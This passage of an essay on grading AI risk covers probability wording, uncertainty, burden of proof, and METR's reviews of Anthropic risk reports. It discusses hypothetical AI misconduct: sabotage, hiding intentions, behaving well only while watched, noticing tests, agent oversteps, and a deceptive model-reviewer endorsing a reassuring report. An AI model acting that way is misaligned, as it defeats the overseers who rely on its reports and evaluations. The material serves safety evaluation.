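| Low | 0.05 to 0.5 | Uses it and regrades after six months |
| Moderate | 0.5 to 5 | Uses it in stages and stops after any serious damage |
| High | Over 5 | Does not use it |

The last column links each grade to an action. If "low" and "moderate" led to the same action, the choice between them would affect only how the judgement was presented.

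Each middle grade spans a factor of ten, so a small error in the estimate rarely changes the grade. But the risk can also grow several times over without changing the grade. Anthropic has partly made up for this by qualifying its grades. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 describes the risk as "very low but not negligible", and Anthropic rated the risk for Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models.

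"Very low" is an absolute grade and "higher than for previous models" is a relative one. The relative grade is useful because it records a rise too small to change the absolute grade, but it would be a poor substitute for the absolute grade. If reviewers accepted any model up to 30% riskier than the last as "about the same", the risk could be almost 14 times as high after ten models without anyone reporting a change.

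A developer can also assess how much risk its model adds to a world that already has its competitors' models. Mowshowitz is glad that Anthropic's August report covers this marginal risk as well as the absolute risk. The two can differ greatly. Five developers could each truthfully report a low marginal risk from models that together pose a high risk, because removing any single model would change little.

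### How readers understand the words

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant about a 65% chance. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent told the story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), which proposed fixed numerical meanings for such phrases.

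Later experiments found the same problem among ordinary readers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assigns a range of probabilities to each of its terms, such as "very unlikely". In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues gave people in 24 countries sentences from the panel's reports, using 17 languages. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they read "very unlikely" as more likely than it was meant to be. Printing the range beside the term brought their readings closer to the official meaning.

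Numerical ranges should appear in the sentence, next to the words they define. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the American intelligence standard on 924 people. On average, 32% of readings matched the standard when people saw only the words, and 66% did when the range followed the word in brackets. Putting the ranges in a table that readers could open, or in a note that appeared when they hovered over the word, made no substantial difference. A company that defines "low" only in an appendix should therefore expect most readers to supply their own definition, and even with the numbers in the sentence, about a third of readings may be wrong.

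Readers can't rely on a common definition of a term like "very unlikely", because official scales differ. The IPCC uses it for a chance below 10%, while the American standard uses it for a chance of 5% to 20%.

Adam Harris and Adam Corner found in 2011 that people interpret the same phrase as a higher probability when the outcome is more severe. A developer that calls the risk of a catastrophe "very low" probably means a much smaller chance than someone who says the same about missing a train, so readers may be adjusting in the wrong direction. The official scales are little help here, since the IPCC's lowest term covers everything below 1%. For severe harm, it would be clearer to write "less than one in 10,000" beside the grade, if the evidence supports that.

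### Whether the cons survive the verdict

Choosing a grade by weighing pros and cons also faces a more general objection. In *Are Conductive Arguments Possible?*, Adler (2013) argues that such arguments are impossible if the cons are supposed to reduce the support for the conclusion while the pros increase it. In Wellman's example, you ought to take your son to the film although the lawn needs cutting. Adler argues that this conclusion holds only if something has nullified the lawn as a consideration. That would leave no con for the pros to outweigh.

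Blair (2013), in *Are conductive arguments really not possible?*, sets out the two propositions that Adler thinks nobody can hold together:

1. The reasoner reaches the conclusion without nullifying the cons.
2. The reasoner accepts the conclusion as true, and so believes it and detaches it from the premises.

To detach a conclusion is to keep using it without the reasons that led to it. When you buy the cinema tickets, you rely on "I ought to take him" and no longer think about the lawn. On Adler's view, you aren't entitled to detach the conclusion while the lawn still counts against its truth.

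Blair, who prepared Adler's paper for publication after Adler's death, later replied that Adler had misread the word "non-conclusive" in the definition of these arguments. The word could describe either the link between premises and conclusion or the reasoner's verdict. If the link is non-conclusive, the premises could all be true and the conclusion false. This is true of most of what we believe on evidence, and we still believe it. If the verdict is non-conclusive, the reasoner has left the matter open, which conflicts with accepting the conclusion as true. Wellman's definition, in which the reasoner draws the conclusion "non-conclusively", fits the first reading well enough.

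Blair's reply seems enough to show that such arguments are possible. If you choose the film over mowing the lawn, the lawn still needs cutting, which is why you might mow it tomorrow. Still, Adler's argument points to a weakness of plain verdicts, which don't reflect the cons. Xie (2016), in *Arguing Conductively or Arguing Strategically?*, observes that people who argue this way mention a few cons but leave the conclusion unqualified. Xie suspects that they often include the cons to make the argument more persuasive rather than to help justify the conclusion.

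A graded conclusion avoids much of this. If the company concludes that the risk is moderate, the agent's oversteps are part of the reason the grade isn't "low", and no longer a reason against the conclusion. The company can therefore believe its verdict without nullifying them. A precise probability would reflect the cons even more fully. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain has already taken the clear sky into account and doesn't have to explain it away.

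This only partly avoids the problem, because grades are coarse. If the oversteps raised the estimate from 0.6 to 0.9 incidents, the grade would still be "moderate". The company can check for this, and for the window dressing that Xie suspects, by asking what its estimate would have been without each con. If the estimate never changes, the cons had no effect on the verdict.

Adler's problem comes up again when the company acts on the grade, because it must either use the agent or not. But it can introduce the agent in stages and stop after the first serious damage, so the cons can still affect how it carries out the decision.

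### Level and confidence

A grade gives the level of risk, while confidence describes how well the evidence supports that level and how far new evidence might move it. Two agents could both be graded "low", one after years of varied use and the other after a week of tests, but the second would need more investigation.

Anthropic sometimes reports its confidence in an assessment separately from the assessment itself. According to Axios, the company wrote that it was "less confident in this assessment" of Model 2, an unreleased internal model, than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability. The American intelligence standard forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

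Confidence is different from the level, but low confidence can raise the level. Suppose the company's best guess is 0.2 incidents, with the true figure equally likely to be higher or lower, and the guess could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. A true figure ten times higher would exceed the guess by 1.8 incidents, but one ten times lower would fall short by only 0.18, so the average of the possibilities is higher than the guess.

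If the errors follow the usual bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is

expected incidents = best guess × e^(σ²/2)

where σ measures the spread. When there is a 90% chance that the guess is right to within a factor *f*, σ is ln *f* / 1.645. On the company's scale, this gives:

| 90% chance that the truth is within | Range | Expected incidents | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factor of 3 | 0.07 to 0.6 | 0.25 | Low |
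| A factor of 10 | 0.02 to 2 | 0.53 | Moderate |
| A factor of 30 | 0.007 to 6 | 1.7 | Moderate |

The best guess is 0.2 in every row, so if the company defines its grades by expected incidents, greater uncertainty can raise the grade without any evidence that the agent is worse than people thought.

### Anthropic's change of grade in August 2026

On 14 August, Anthropic raised its misalignment grade from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company as saying that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Anthropic had asked an instance of its model Mythos 5, with access to internal documents and messages, to review the draft. The model's published review described the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company", with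 senior people on both sides.

Later findings gave the doubters some support. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident to the three the company disclosed on 30 July. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and the company's first search had missed it. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. If uncertainty raised the grade, a search like this could help lower it.

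The August report makes another change from "very low" to "low", this time to a past grade. According to The Next Web, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested the models. The gap lasted eleven months, and about 50,000 people had access. Anthropic had not considered these platforms when it graded the risk in February. It now thinks the grade should have been "low", even though its staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the conversations they read.

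In the filter case, Anthropic had left a con off its list in February, whereas in the misalignment case it trusted its own reasoning less than before. These reasons overlap somewhat, because Anthropic also concluded from the filter problem that other unknown gaps were more likely. But a reader who saw only the grades couldn't tell that they had changed for different reasons.

The August report appears to be the latest in the series. METR published reviews of it in October and November. At a six-month interval, the next report would be due by mid-February 2027.

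### Should uncertainty raise a grade?

Expected harm is one reason to let doubt affect the grade, as the table above showed. Another is that developers would otherwise have an incentive to look less carefully, since they would have fewer findings to report and no penalty for what they didn't know.

Mowshowitz agrees with the August decision, arguing that doubt about Anthropic's whole way of modelling the risk is enough to justify "low" even for someone who accepts all its claims. Mowshowitz also notices that the grade could hardly have been lower, because one of those claims puts the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment at "low", and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. Either Anthropic used "low" more loosely in that claim than in its overall grade, or its arguments never supported "very low". This is a good reason to grade every claim in a report on the same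 scale as the verdict.

However, a grade that mixes danger with doubt is harder to interpret. Customers may think the models have become more dangerous, and engineers may not know whether to fix the model or improve the tests. Doubt can also be counted twice if the estimates were already cautious and someone then raises the grade a step for safety. And a higher grade can be an easy way to look modest if nothing follows from it. Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly.

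Much of this disagreement comes from not having a rule for turning a spread of possibilities into one grade. Suppose a company gives a 70% chance that the true level is "very low", 20% that it is "low", 8% that it is "moderate" and 2% that it is "high". Typical figures for the four levels might be 0.02, 0.2, 2 and 20 incidents. Then:

- **The most probable level** is "very low".
- **The lowest level that the truth has at most a 10% chance of exceeding** is "low".
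- **The expected number of incidents** is 0.61, which is "moderate". Two-thirds of it comes from the 2% chance of "high".

Someone with these beliefs could say that the arguments probably support "very low" and still publish any of the three grades. For severe harm, the first rule seems wrong because it ignores the unlikely levels that matter most. It is therefore reasonable to let uncertainty raise the grade if the report also gives the grade that the arguments would support without the extra doubt, as Anthropic did. Naming the evidence that would lower the grade again would also help.

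### The burden of proof

Whoever has the burden of proof must give reasons, and loses if the reasons aren't good enough. In grading, the burden of proof amounts to a default grade, which stands when the evidence can't settle which grade is right.

The default grade determines who has the burden of proof, which can make a large difference to the final grade. In the previous section, the company's evidence was compatible with anything from about 0.02 to 3.3 incidents in 100,000 tasks. If the company starts from "high" and moves down only when the evidence rules out the higher grade, it gets to "moderate", because 3.3 is less than 5, and stops there, because the range extends well above 0.5. If it starts from "very low" and moves up only when the evidence rules out the lower grade, it stays at "very low", because 0.02 is less than 0.05.

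It seems fair to put the burden of proof on the company, because it has most of the evidence and profits from the agent, while other people may suffer if the grade is wrong. But the burden has to be possible to meet. No developer can prove that it has overlooked nothing, and "you may have missed something" can be said against any safety argument. Once the company has made a reasonable case, it should have to answer further only if a critic raises a specific doubt, such as that the pilot tasks were routine.

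Failing to meet the burden doesn't make the conclusion false. Anthropic argued in a February report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, which is a judgement about the argument. A reviewer could say the same of a grade that later proved right.

### From thresholds to overall assessments

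Anthropic's scaling policy used to settle the burden of proof with a rule. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. The policy relied on capability thresholds, which are descriptions of dangerous abilities. A model that reached one needed a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level standard.

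Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, has a main section on risk reports and puts its notes on safety levels in an appendix. An overall assessment of the risk has taken over much of the role that the levels used to have.

Anthropic still uses thresholds, but its August report gives new wording for two of them, one about automating AI research and one about novel biological and chemical weapons. The weapons threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who might build such weapons. It now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that the company thinks its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

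A threshold's main advantage is that it commits the developer in advance. Its weakness is that a model can cross it without being very dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An overall assessment can take account of both facts, but the developer judges its own argument and can find a reason to carry on whenever a threshold becomes inconvenient.

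Critics think this danger is serious. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes several complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, including that the new policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. In an earlier post, Mowshowitz accepted that a company must sometimes loosen its rules, but wanted it to honour thresholds even in cases that seem not to count, because commitments are meant to hold in such cases.

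A company can assess the risk as a whole and still commit beforehand to what it will do at each grade, as in the last column of the coding-agent scale. It would then be free to weigh the evidence however it thought best, but not to ignore the resulting grade. This works only if the company can't easily change the scale when it dislikes a grade.

### Grading the coding agent

The company decides to base the grade on the expected number of incidents, including those expected if its argument is wrong. The earlier calculation put this number at 1.18, so the grade is "moderate". That calculation used 90% confidence in the argument, 0.2 incidents if the argument is right and a guess of ten if it is wrong.

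The inputs are rough estimates, but the grade depends on them only loosely. With the other figures unchanged, it would stay "moderate" for any confidence between about 51% and 97%, or for any guess between about 3 and 48 incidents. Someone arguing for "low" would have to justify more than 97% confidence or a much milder worst case, which is difficult given the routine pilot and the 12 oversteps.

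What would move the grade one step is experience with the harder work that the pilot left out. If the argument is wrong, the company should expect two incidents in the first 20,000 tasks, and the chance of seeing none is about 14%. If it is right, the chance is 96%. A clean start is then about seven times as probable if the argument is right, which raises the odds in its favour from 9 to 1 to about 64 to 1. The same method gives the other rows:

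| Result in real use | Chance that the argument is wrong | Expected incidents per 100,000 tasks | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10% | 1.18 | Moderate |
| 10,000 tasks without serious damage | 4% | 0.6 | Moderate |
| 20,000 tasks without serious damage | 1.5% | 0.35 | Low |
| Serious damage within 10,000 tasks | 78% | 7.8 | High |

20,000 clean tasks would lower the grade to "low", and one serious incident in the first 10,000 would raise it to "high". The clean pilot was just as long, but its tasks were routine, so the new tasks would have to be a fair sample of the real work. The company would also have to notice any damage soon after it happened. An agent that behaved well only while closely watched could pass this test, as it could have passed the others.

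The company could reach "low" sooner by changing the system. If it enforced the agent's permissions automatically and kept the agent away from live customer data, the ten incidents might fall to two. The expected total would then be 0.38, even if confidence in the argument did not increase.

Until one of these things happens, the company could publish its verdict as "moderate risk (0.5 to 5 incidents of serious damage in 100,000 tasks), provided each reviewer checks no more than 80 changes a day". It should also state its confidence in that grade and say that it will grade the agent again after 20,000 tasks.

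## Reviewing someone else's weighing

An outside reviewer has to judge both whether a grade is right and whether the reasons given for it are good enough, and the answers can differ. Suppose the company with the coding agent had published "low" at the start, citing only its clean pilot, and a reviewer read the argument after the agent had done 20,000 real tasks without serious damage. On the earlier figures, the company should expect 0.35 incidents per 100,000 tasks after that record, so "low" would be correct. But the pilot tasks were routine, so they never supported that grade. Before the 20,000 real tasks began, the chance of serious damage during them was about 12% on the same figures, and customers relied on a grade that understated it.

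In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), METR accepted Anthropic's grade of "very low" but found the argument for it inadequate.

### Anthropic's argument and the staff survey

The section under review concerned the danger that a model could carry out research and development (R&D) by itself, including research on building more powerful AI. Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6 had three steps:

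1. The model is not close to fully automating R&D in key fields. Anthropic uses AI research, the field it knows best, as an early indicator for the others.
2. This is enough to consider the risk low for the time being.
3. There is therefore a very low risk that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, will cause a catastrophe by automating R&D, whatever the field.

Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were too easy for Opus 4.6, so the first step depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software through which a model acts). The most reassuring answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

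Five of the 16 people at first gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them only after the follow-up, and one gave no direct answer.

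### METR's objections

METR sorts its objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's conclusion. A significant issue creates real doubt about a claim, though METR doesn't think it affects the conclusion, and a critical issue probably does affect it. METR wrote two versions of the May review, and between them they contain these objections:

| Objection | Severity |
|---|---|
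| The lowest answer in the survey covers everything from 0% to 50% | Significant |
| People may judge AI's effect on their own work badly | Significant |
| Anthropic doesn't argue for using AI research as an early indicator for other fields | Significant |
| AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant |
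| It followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk | Minor |
| The survey's title and wording hinted at the expected answer | Minor |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor |
| The report left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements to scaffolding | Minor |

The tiny sample is only a minor issue, because even if 1,600 people had all chosen "under 50%", the true probability could still have been 49%. More respondents would have shown more precisely how many staff held that opinion, but the argument didn't need that. METR recommends adding an option such as "under 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

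METR doubts staff judgement because of its own randomised trials of AI tools. In the best-known trial, from 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The same mistake would lead staff to overrate a model, which would make the survey too pessimistic about risk. So the trial is a reason to widen the uncertainty around the survey's result, but not to assume that the true risk is higher. METR was especially sceptical that people who had spent little time with a model could judge the most it might achieve.

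METR, which saw only summaries of the exchanges, had no reason to think that anyone felt pressure to change their answer. The follow-up is a problem even without such pressure, because Anthropic gave five people a chance to correct a misunderstanding but not the other eleven. If three of those eleven had been imagining a harder threshold than the real one, their mistakes would have stayed in the results.

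The survey's wording also favoured a lower estimate of the risk. The title named ASL-4, the AI Safety Level that the survey was meant to help rule in or out, and the key table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". The miscounted answer and the missing word "modest" made the risk look lower too. METR rates a claim by its worst issue, so a claim with ten minor issues can still count as sufficiently supported. This resembles the rule in Carneades that several modest pros never add up to a strong one. A reviewer should also consider the combined effect of minor issues, particularly when they all err in the same direction.

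The objection about the overlooked route to harm is different because no survey could answer it. METR imagines AI systems that do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the overall direction. Progress could then speed up dramatically without full automation of research. In that case, the first step of Anthropic's argument would be true, but the second could still fail. METR's ratings reflect this. It agreed with the first and third steps but was "uncertain" about the second, which was supposed to connect them. As worded, the second step also supports only "low", a worse grade than the third step's "very low".

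Later events showed that this route was worth worrying about. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated in November that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although human researchers were still in control. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. This shows that an argument limited to full automation could miss a large change, though it doesn't show that Opus 4.6 was dangerous, because much of the work involved newer models.

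### Accepting a grade on later evidence

METR would probably have rejected the "very low" grade if it had seen only the original report. Anthropic privately shared more evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, which lowered METR's estimate of the risk, but not enough to justify the grade. METR accepted the grade because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research.

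This is a sound judgement about the grade, because a reviewer that ignored its own test results would give readers a less accurate idea of the danger. But the weight of the missing reports depends on how likely reports would have been if the model had the ability. Suppose there was a 90% chance that someone would have noticed the ability and reported it. The absence of reports would then be ten times as likely if the model lacked the ability as if it had it. A 90% chance seems plausible for fields in which many outsiders were trying to get the most out of the model.

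A lack of reports is weaker evidence when the work is AI research, because the first people to see a model automate it would probably be employees of AI companies, which have commercial reasons to keep quiet. METR's own tests are better evidence here because they don't depend on anyone choosing to report.

The later evidence does not fix the February argument, though. Anthropic needed a justification when it released the model, before there were months of use to draw on. If the model had been dangerous, people might have found out during those months through actual harm. This kind of evidence also will not always be available, since an internal model such as Model 2 has no public record for a reviewer to cite.

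METR's severity labels partly hide this distinction. METR says that without outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers had not reassured it enough. With that evidence, it rated no issue critical, so a reader who looks only at the labels could think the report nearly justified its conclusion. It would be clearer to rate each issue twice, once on the evidence in the report and once on everything the reviewer knows.

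The two versions of the review raise a similar difficulty. On 27 April, METR sent Anthropic one review of the report as it stood and another that allowed for corrections METR expected the company to make. The second drops the objection about the missing answer and rates the information as sufficient. METR recommends reading the original version. The correction makes the description of the survey accurate, but it doesn't make 15 answers of "under 50%" any stronger as evidence.

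### The two reviews of sabotage reports

METR had already reviewed two Anthropic reports about sabotage by misaligned models, and it agreed with the grade both times. Its view of the supporting argument varied much more:

| Review | Did the stated reasons support the grade? | Role of outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Yes, with reservations | Minor |
| March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | Mostly, but several subclaims were weak | Raised METR's confidence |
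| May 2026, automated R&D | No | Needed to accept the grade |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) disagreed with Anthropic mainly about whether Opus 4 could hide its intentions. Anthropic claimed that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but pointed out that a model might pursue a bad goal "instinctually", without writing it down, so people who read its reasoning would find no sign of it. METR thought this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, so it lowered its confidence only slightly.

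The review also gives a clear example of a pro that fails Govier's test of relevance. People could easily trick Opus 4 into breaking its rules, and Anthropic had cited this as a sign that the model could not carry out very complex plans. METR replied that this was barely any evidence, because a capable model can be easy to trick.

METR also complained that the report did not make clear how much each source of evidence mattered, and asked Anthropic to say which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence were wrong. This is probably the most useful question a reviewer can ask about a weighing of pros and cons. In the coding-agent example, the company could answer that its grade depends heavily on the 90% confidence in the argument and hardly at all on the previous model's record. A reviewer with limited time would then know what to focus on.

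An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the published version lists nine minor and three significant ones. Between the two versions, Anthropic fixed many of the problems and METR added some new issues to its list. The final count is therefore a poor measure of how good the argument was when the reviewers first saw it.

METR also states the grade inconsistently. In its summary it agrees that the risk is "low", but in the body it agrees that the risk is "very low". Anthropic once corrected the same mistake in a system card. Reviewers who agree with a grade should repeat it exactly. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the reviewers agree with it or are proposing a different one.

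The second report graded the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 as very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) mainly disputed how sensitive the alignment assessment was. The model might have noticed it was being tested, and that possibility undercuts its good results, as C3 undercuts the coding agent's. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught, so the assessment might have missed more.

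METR (2026) was more confident in the grade because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks and no major incidents or dramatic new capabilities had emerged. This is weaker support than the similar point in the May review. Anthropic defines sabotage by its contribution to *later* catastrophes, so successful sabotage might have no visible effects for months. If the chance of noticing sabotage within those weeks were 20%, seeing none would be only 1.25 times as probable with a harmless model as with a saboteur. The absence of dramatic capabilities is more informative, because users would have had reason to show them off.

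### What reviewers could see and publish

A reviewer can't weigh evidence that the developer withholds. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time, which can make their evaluations less rigorous. They add that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

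METR's access has varied widely. For the October 2025 review, Anthropic provided the full report, a draft of its own internal review, sample data and interviews with key employees. Anthropic also filled in a checklist of assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. METR published the checklist but not Anthropic's answers. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. For the March review, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. For the May review, it saw the survey questions and could question staff in a shared chat channel. But Jurkovic and colleagues, who had only the internal version of the August 2026 report, call their review "relatively lightweight".

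Anthropic could also veto publication of the May review and the one by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it used neither that power nor its right to redact. Even an unused veto limits how much readers can learn from a favourable review, since they can't be sure that an unfavourable one would have appeared. The terms of the May review reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review had followed.

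Redactions are a separate issue. For the pilot report, METR assessed Anthropic's redactions on four criteria:

- **Scope.** What sort of information did the company remove, and how much?
- **Justification.** Are its public reasons for removing it good ones?
- **Balance.** Does the company's interest in secrecy outweigh the public's interest in knowing?
- **Materiality.** Does any of the missing information bear on the reviewer's disagreements with the report?

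Whether a redaction is material matters most when someone is checking a weighing, because a single redacted sentence may contain the most important consideration. METR found that the only material redactions in the pilot report concerned how the models differed from one another and from earlier models. It recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed, and Anthropic added some details to the public version.

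The redactions a year later were far more serious. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a defence by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too.

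That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it doesn't give readers any more evidence. They have only METR's word, a single consideration whose weight depends on METR's skill and independence. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the loss greater because readers can't tell whether they would have interpreted it as METR did.

Under an arrangement Anthropic announced in October 2026, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined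 redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what they cover.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. METR is in the top tier, and other evaluators get less access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in this tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

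OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisation to delay publication.

These arrangements help most with checking whether a grade is right, because the reviewers can look for cons that the developer never listed. Independence is still a weakness, because the companies choose their reviewers, and METR says that developers have given it free access and tokens (units of model use) for its research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) finds METR's arrangement with Anthropic far less rigorous than the independence required of bank examiners, to whom Anthropic had compared METR's staff.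 Other bodies could commission a review. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, had the power to request a review of the August report but hadn't used it.

### A review by a Claude model

Mythos 5's review of the August misalignment argument fills about two pages of Anthropic's report, directly after the overall risk assessment. A model with access to internal documents can read far more of them than a small team can, and it may find places where the report differs from what employees wrote to one another.

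Mythos 5's approval of the draft is limited as evidence because Mythos 5 is one of the models whose risk the argument is meant to assess. If it were misaligned and good at hiding this, it would have a reason to approve a reassuring report. Suppose an honest model would approve the draft 80% of the time and a deceptive one 95%. Approval would then multiply the odds that the model is honest by 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84, so it would be slight evidence that the model is deceptive. These figures are invented, but it is hard to think of realistic ones that would make approval strong evidence of honesty.

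Specific criticism from a model can be much more useful, because people can check it without trusting the model. For example, anyone with access to the same messages could confirm Mythos 5's remark that senior staff disagreed about the grade. The remark was also unflattering to the company, which is some sign that neither the model nor its editors were only looking for reassurance. But a deceptive model could gain trust by raising true and fairly harmless objections while leaving out the one that mattered.

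Anthropic trained this reviewer, gave it the documents and published the result, so the review isn't independent in the way that METR's is meant to be. Using another developer's model would reduce the conflict of interest, though that model might miss some of the same errors if it had been trained on similar data. Anthropic could also test a model's skill by planting errors in a draft, such as a survey answer counted the wrong way, and seeing how many the model found, much like the dangerous changes planted for the human reviewers of the coding agent. This test would measure the model's ability to find errors, but not whether it uses that ability fully in every review.

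### A checklist for reviewers

1. Copy out the exact grade, the systems and period it covers, and any conditions. Use the same words in your verdict.
2. List the cons and routes to harm that you would expect before reading the authors' own list. Then put Govier's questions to every consideration on either list.
3. Ask the authors which considerations would change the grade if they were false, and check those first, against the raw data where possible.
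4. Find the step that leads from the considerations to the grade. Ask whether everything before it could be true and the grade still be wrong.
5. Rate the problems separately and then together, noting whether they all push the grade in one direction.
6. Give one verdict on the argument as written and another on the grade. For the second, name any evidence from outside the report and say when it became available.
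7. If the authors revise their report, keep the review of the original and say what changed.
8. State what you were allowed to see, who could redact or veto your review, and whether anything missing from the public version affected your conclusions.

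## Whether the justification should be written out

The company with the coding agent could publish only the grade "moderate", its conditions and a date for the next review. Or it could publish every consideration, the weight it gave each one and the calculation behind the grade. Writing all this down takes time and gives critics something to attack. Some psychologists have also found that explaining a judgement can make it worse.

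### What other people can do with written reasons

Written reasons let people find out where they disagree. The company got its figure of 1.18 expected incidents from three numbers: 90% confidence in its argument, 0.2 incidents if the argument is right and ten if it is wrong. Suppose two colleagues both think the grade should be "low". One would raise the confidence to 99%, which gives 0.3 incidents. The other accepts 90% but expects only two incidents if the argument is wrong, which gives 0.38. If they wrote down only their grades, they would seem to agree. From their numbers, a reader can see that the first still has to explain why a routine pilot deserves so much trust, and the second has to explain what limits the damage the agent can do.

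A written justification is also easier to revise when one fact changes. Suppose the company plants 50 subtler dangerous changes and the reviewers catch 35 instead of 45. The expected number of incidents if the argument is right rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and the total rises to 1.54, which is still "moderate". If the other two numbers stay the same, no result from the reviewers could change the grade, because perfect reviewers would bring the total down to 1.0 and reviewers who caught nothing would raise it to 2.8. Without this calculation, the company could easily have spent months improving its reviewers in the hope of reaching "low".

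A third use of a written justification is to compare similar cases. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is usually more general than the decision it supports, so people who give one commit themselves in later cases too. If six minutes of review per change counts in this agent's favour, it should count in the next agent's favour too, unless the company can point to a difference. Schauer recognised that this commitment is also a drawback, because people may not want to bind themselves before they know what the later cases will be.

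Finally, a written record can name who accepted each doubt, so that there is someone to ask if the doubt proves justified.

Anthropic corrected its report on Mythos Preview because of a criticism of this kind. Readers could take one sentence in the original to mean that the company saw an achievable path to keeping risk low in future. A critic objected that no available path had even a 10% chance of keeping the total existential risk from Anthropic below 2%, and that many of the company's staff did not believe such a path existed. Anthropic answered that it had meant only the alignment failures it had found in Mythos Preview, and changed the text to claim an achievable path to "significant improvement" on at least those failures.

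The critic could make this objection because Anthropic had put the claim in writing. Anthropic then narrowed the claim to what it was prepared to defend, but the "very low" grade stayed the same, and the new sentence does not answer the critic's point about future models.

### What current rules require

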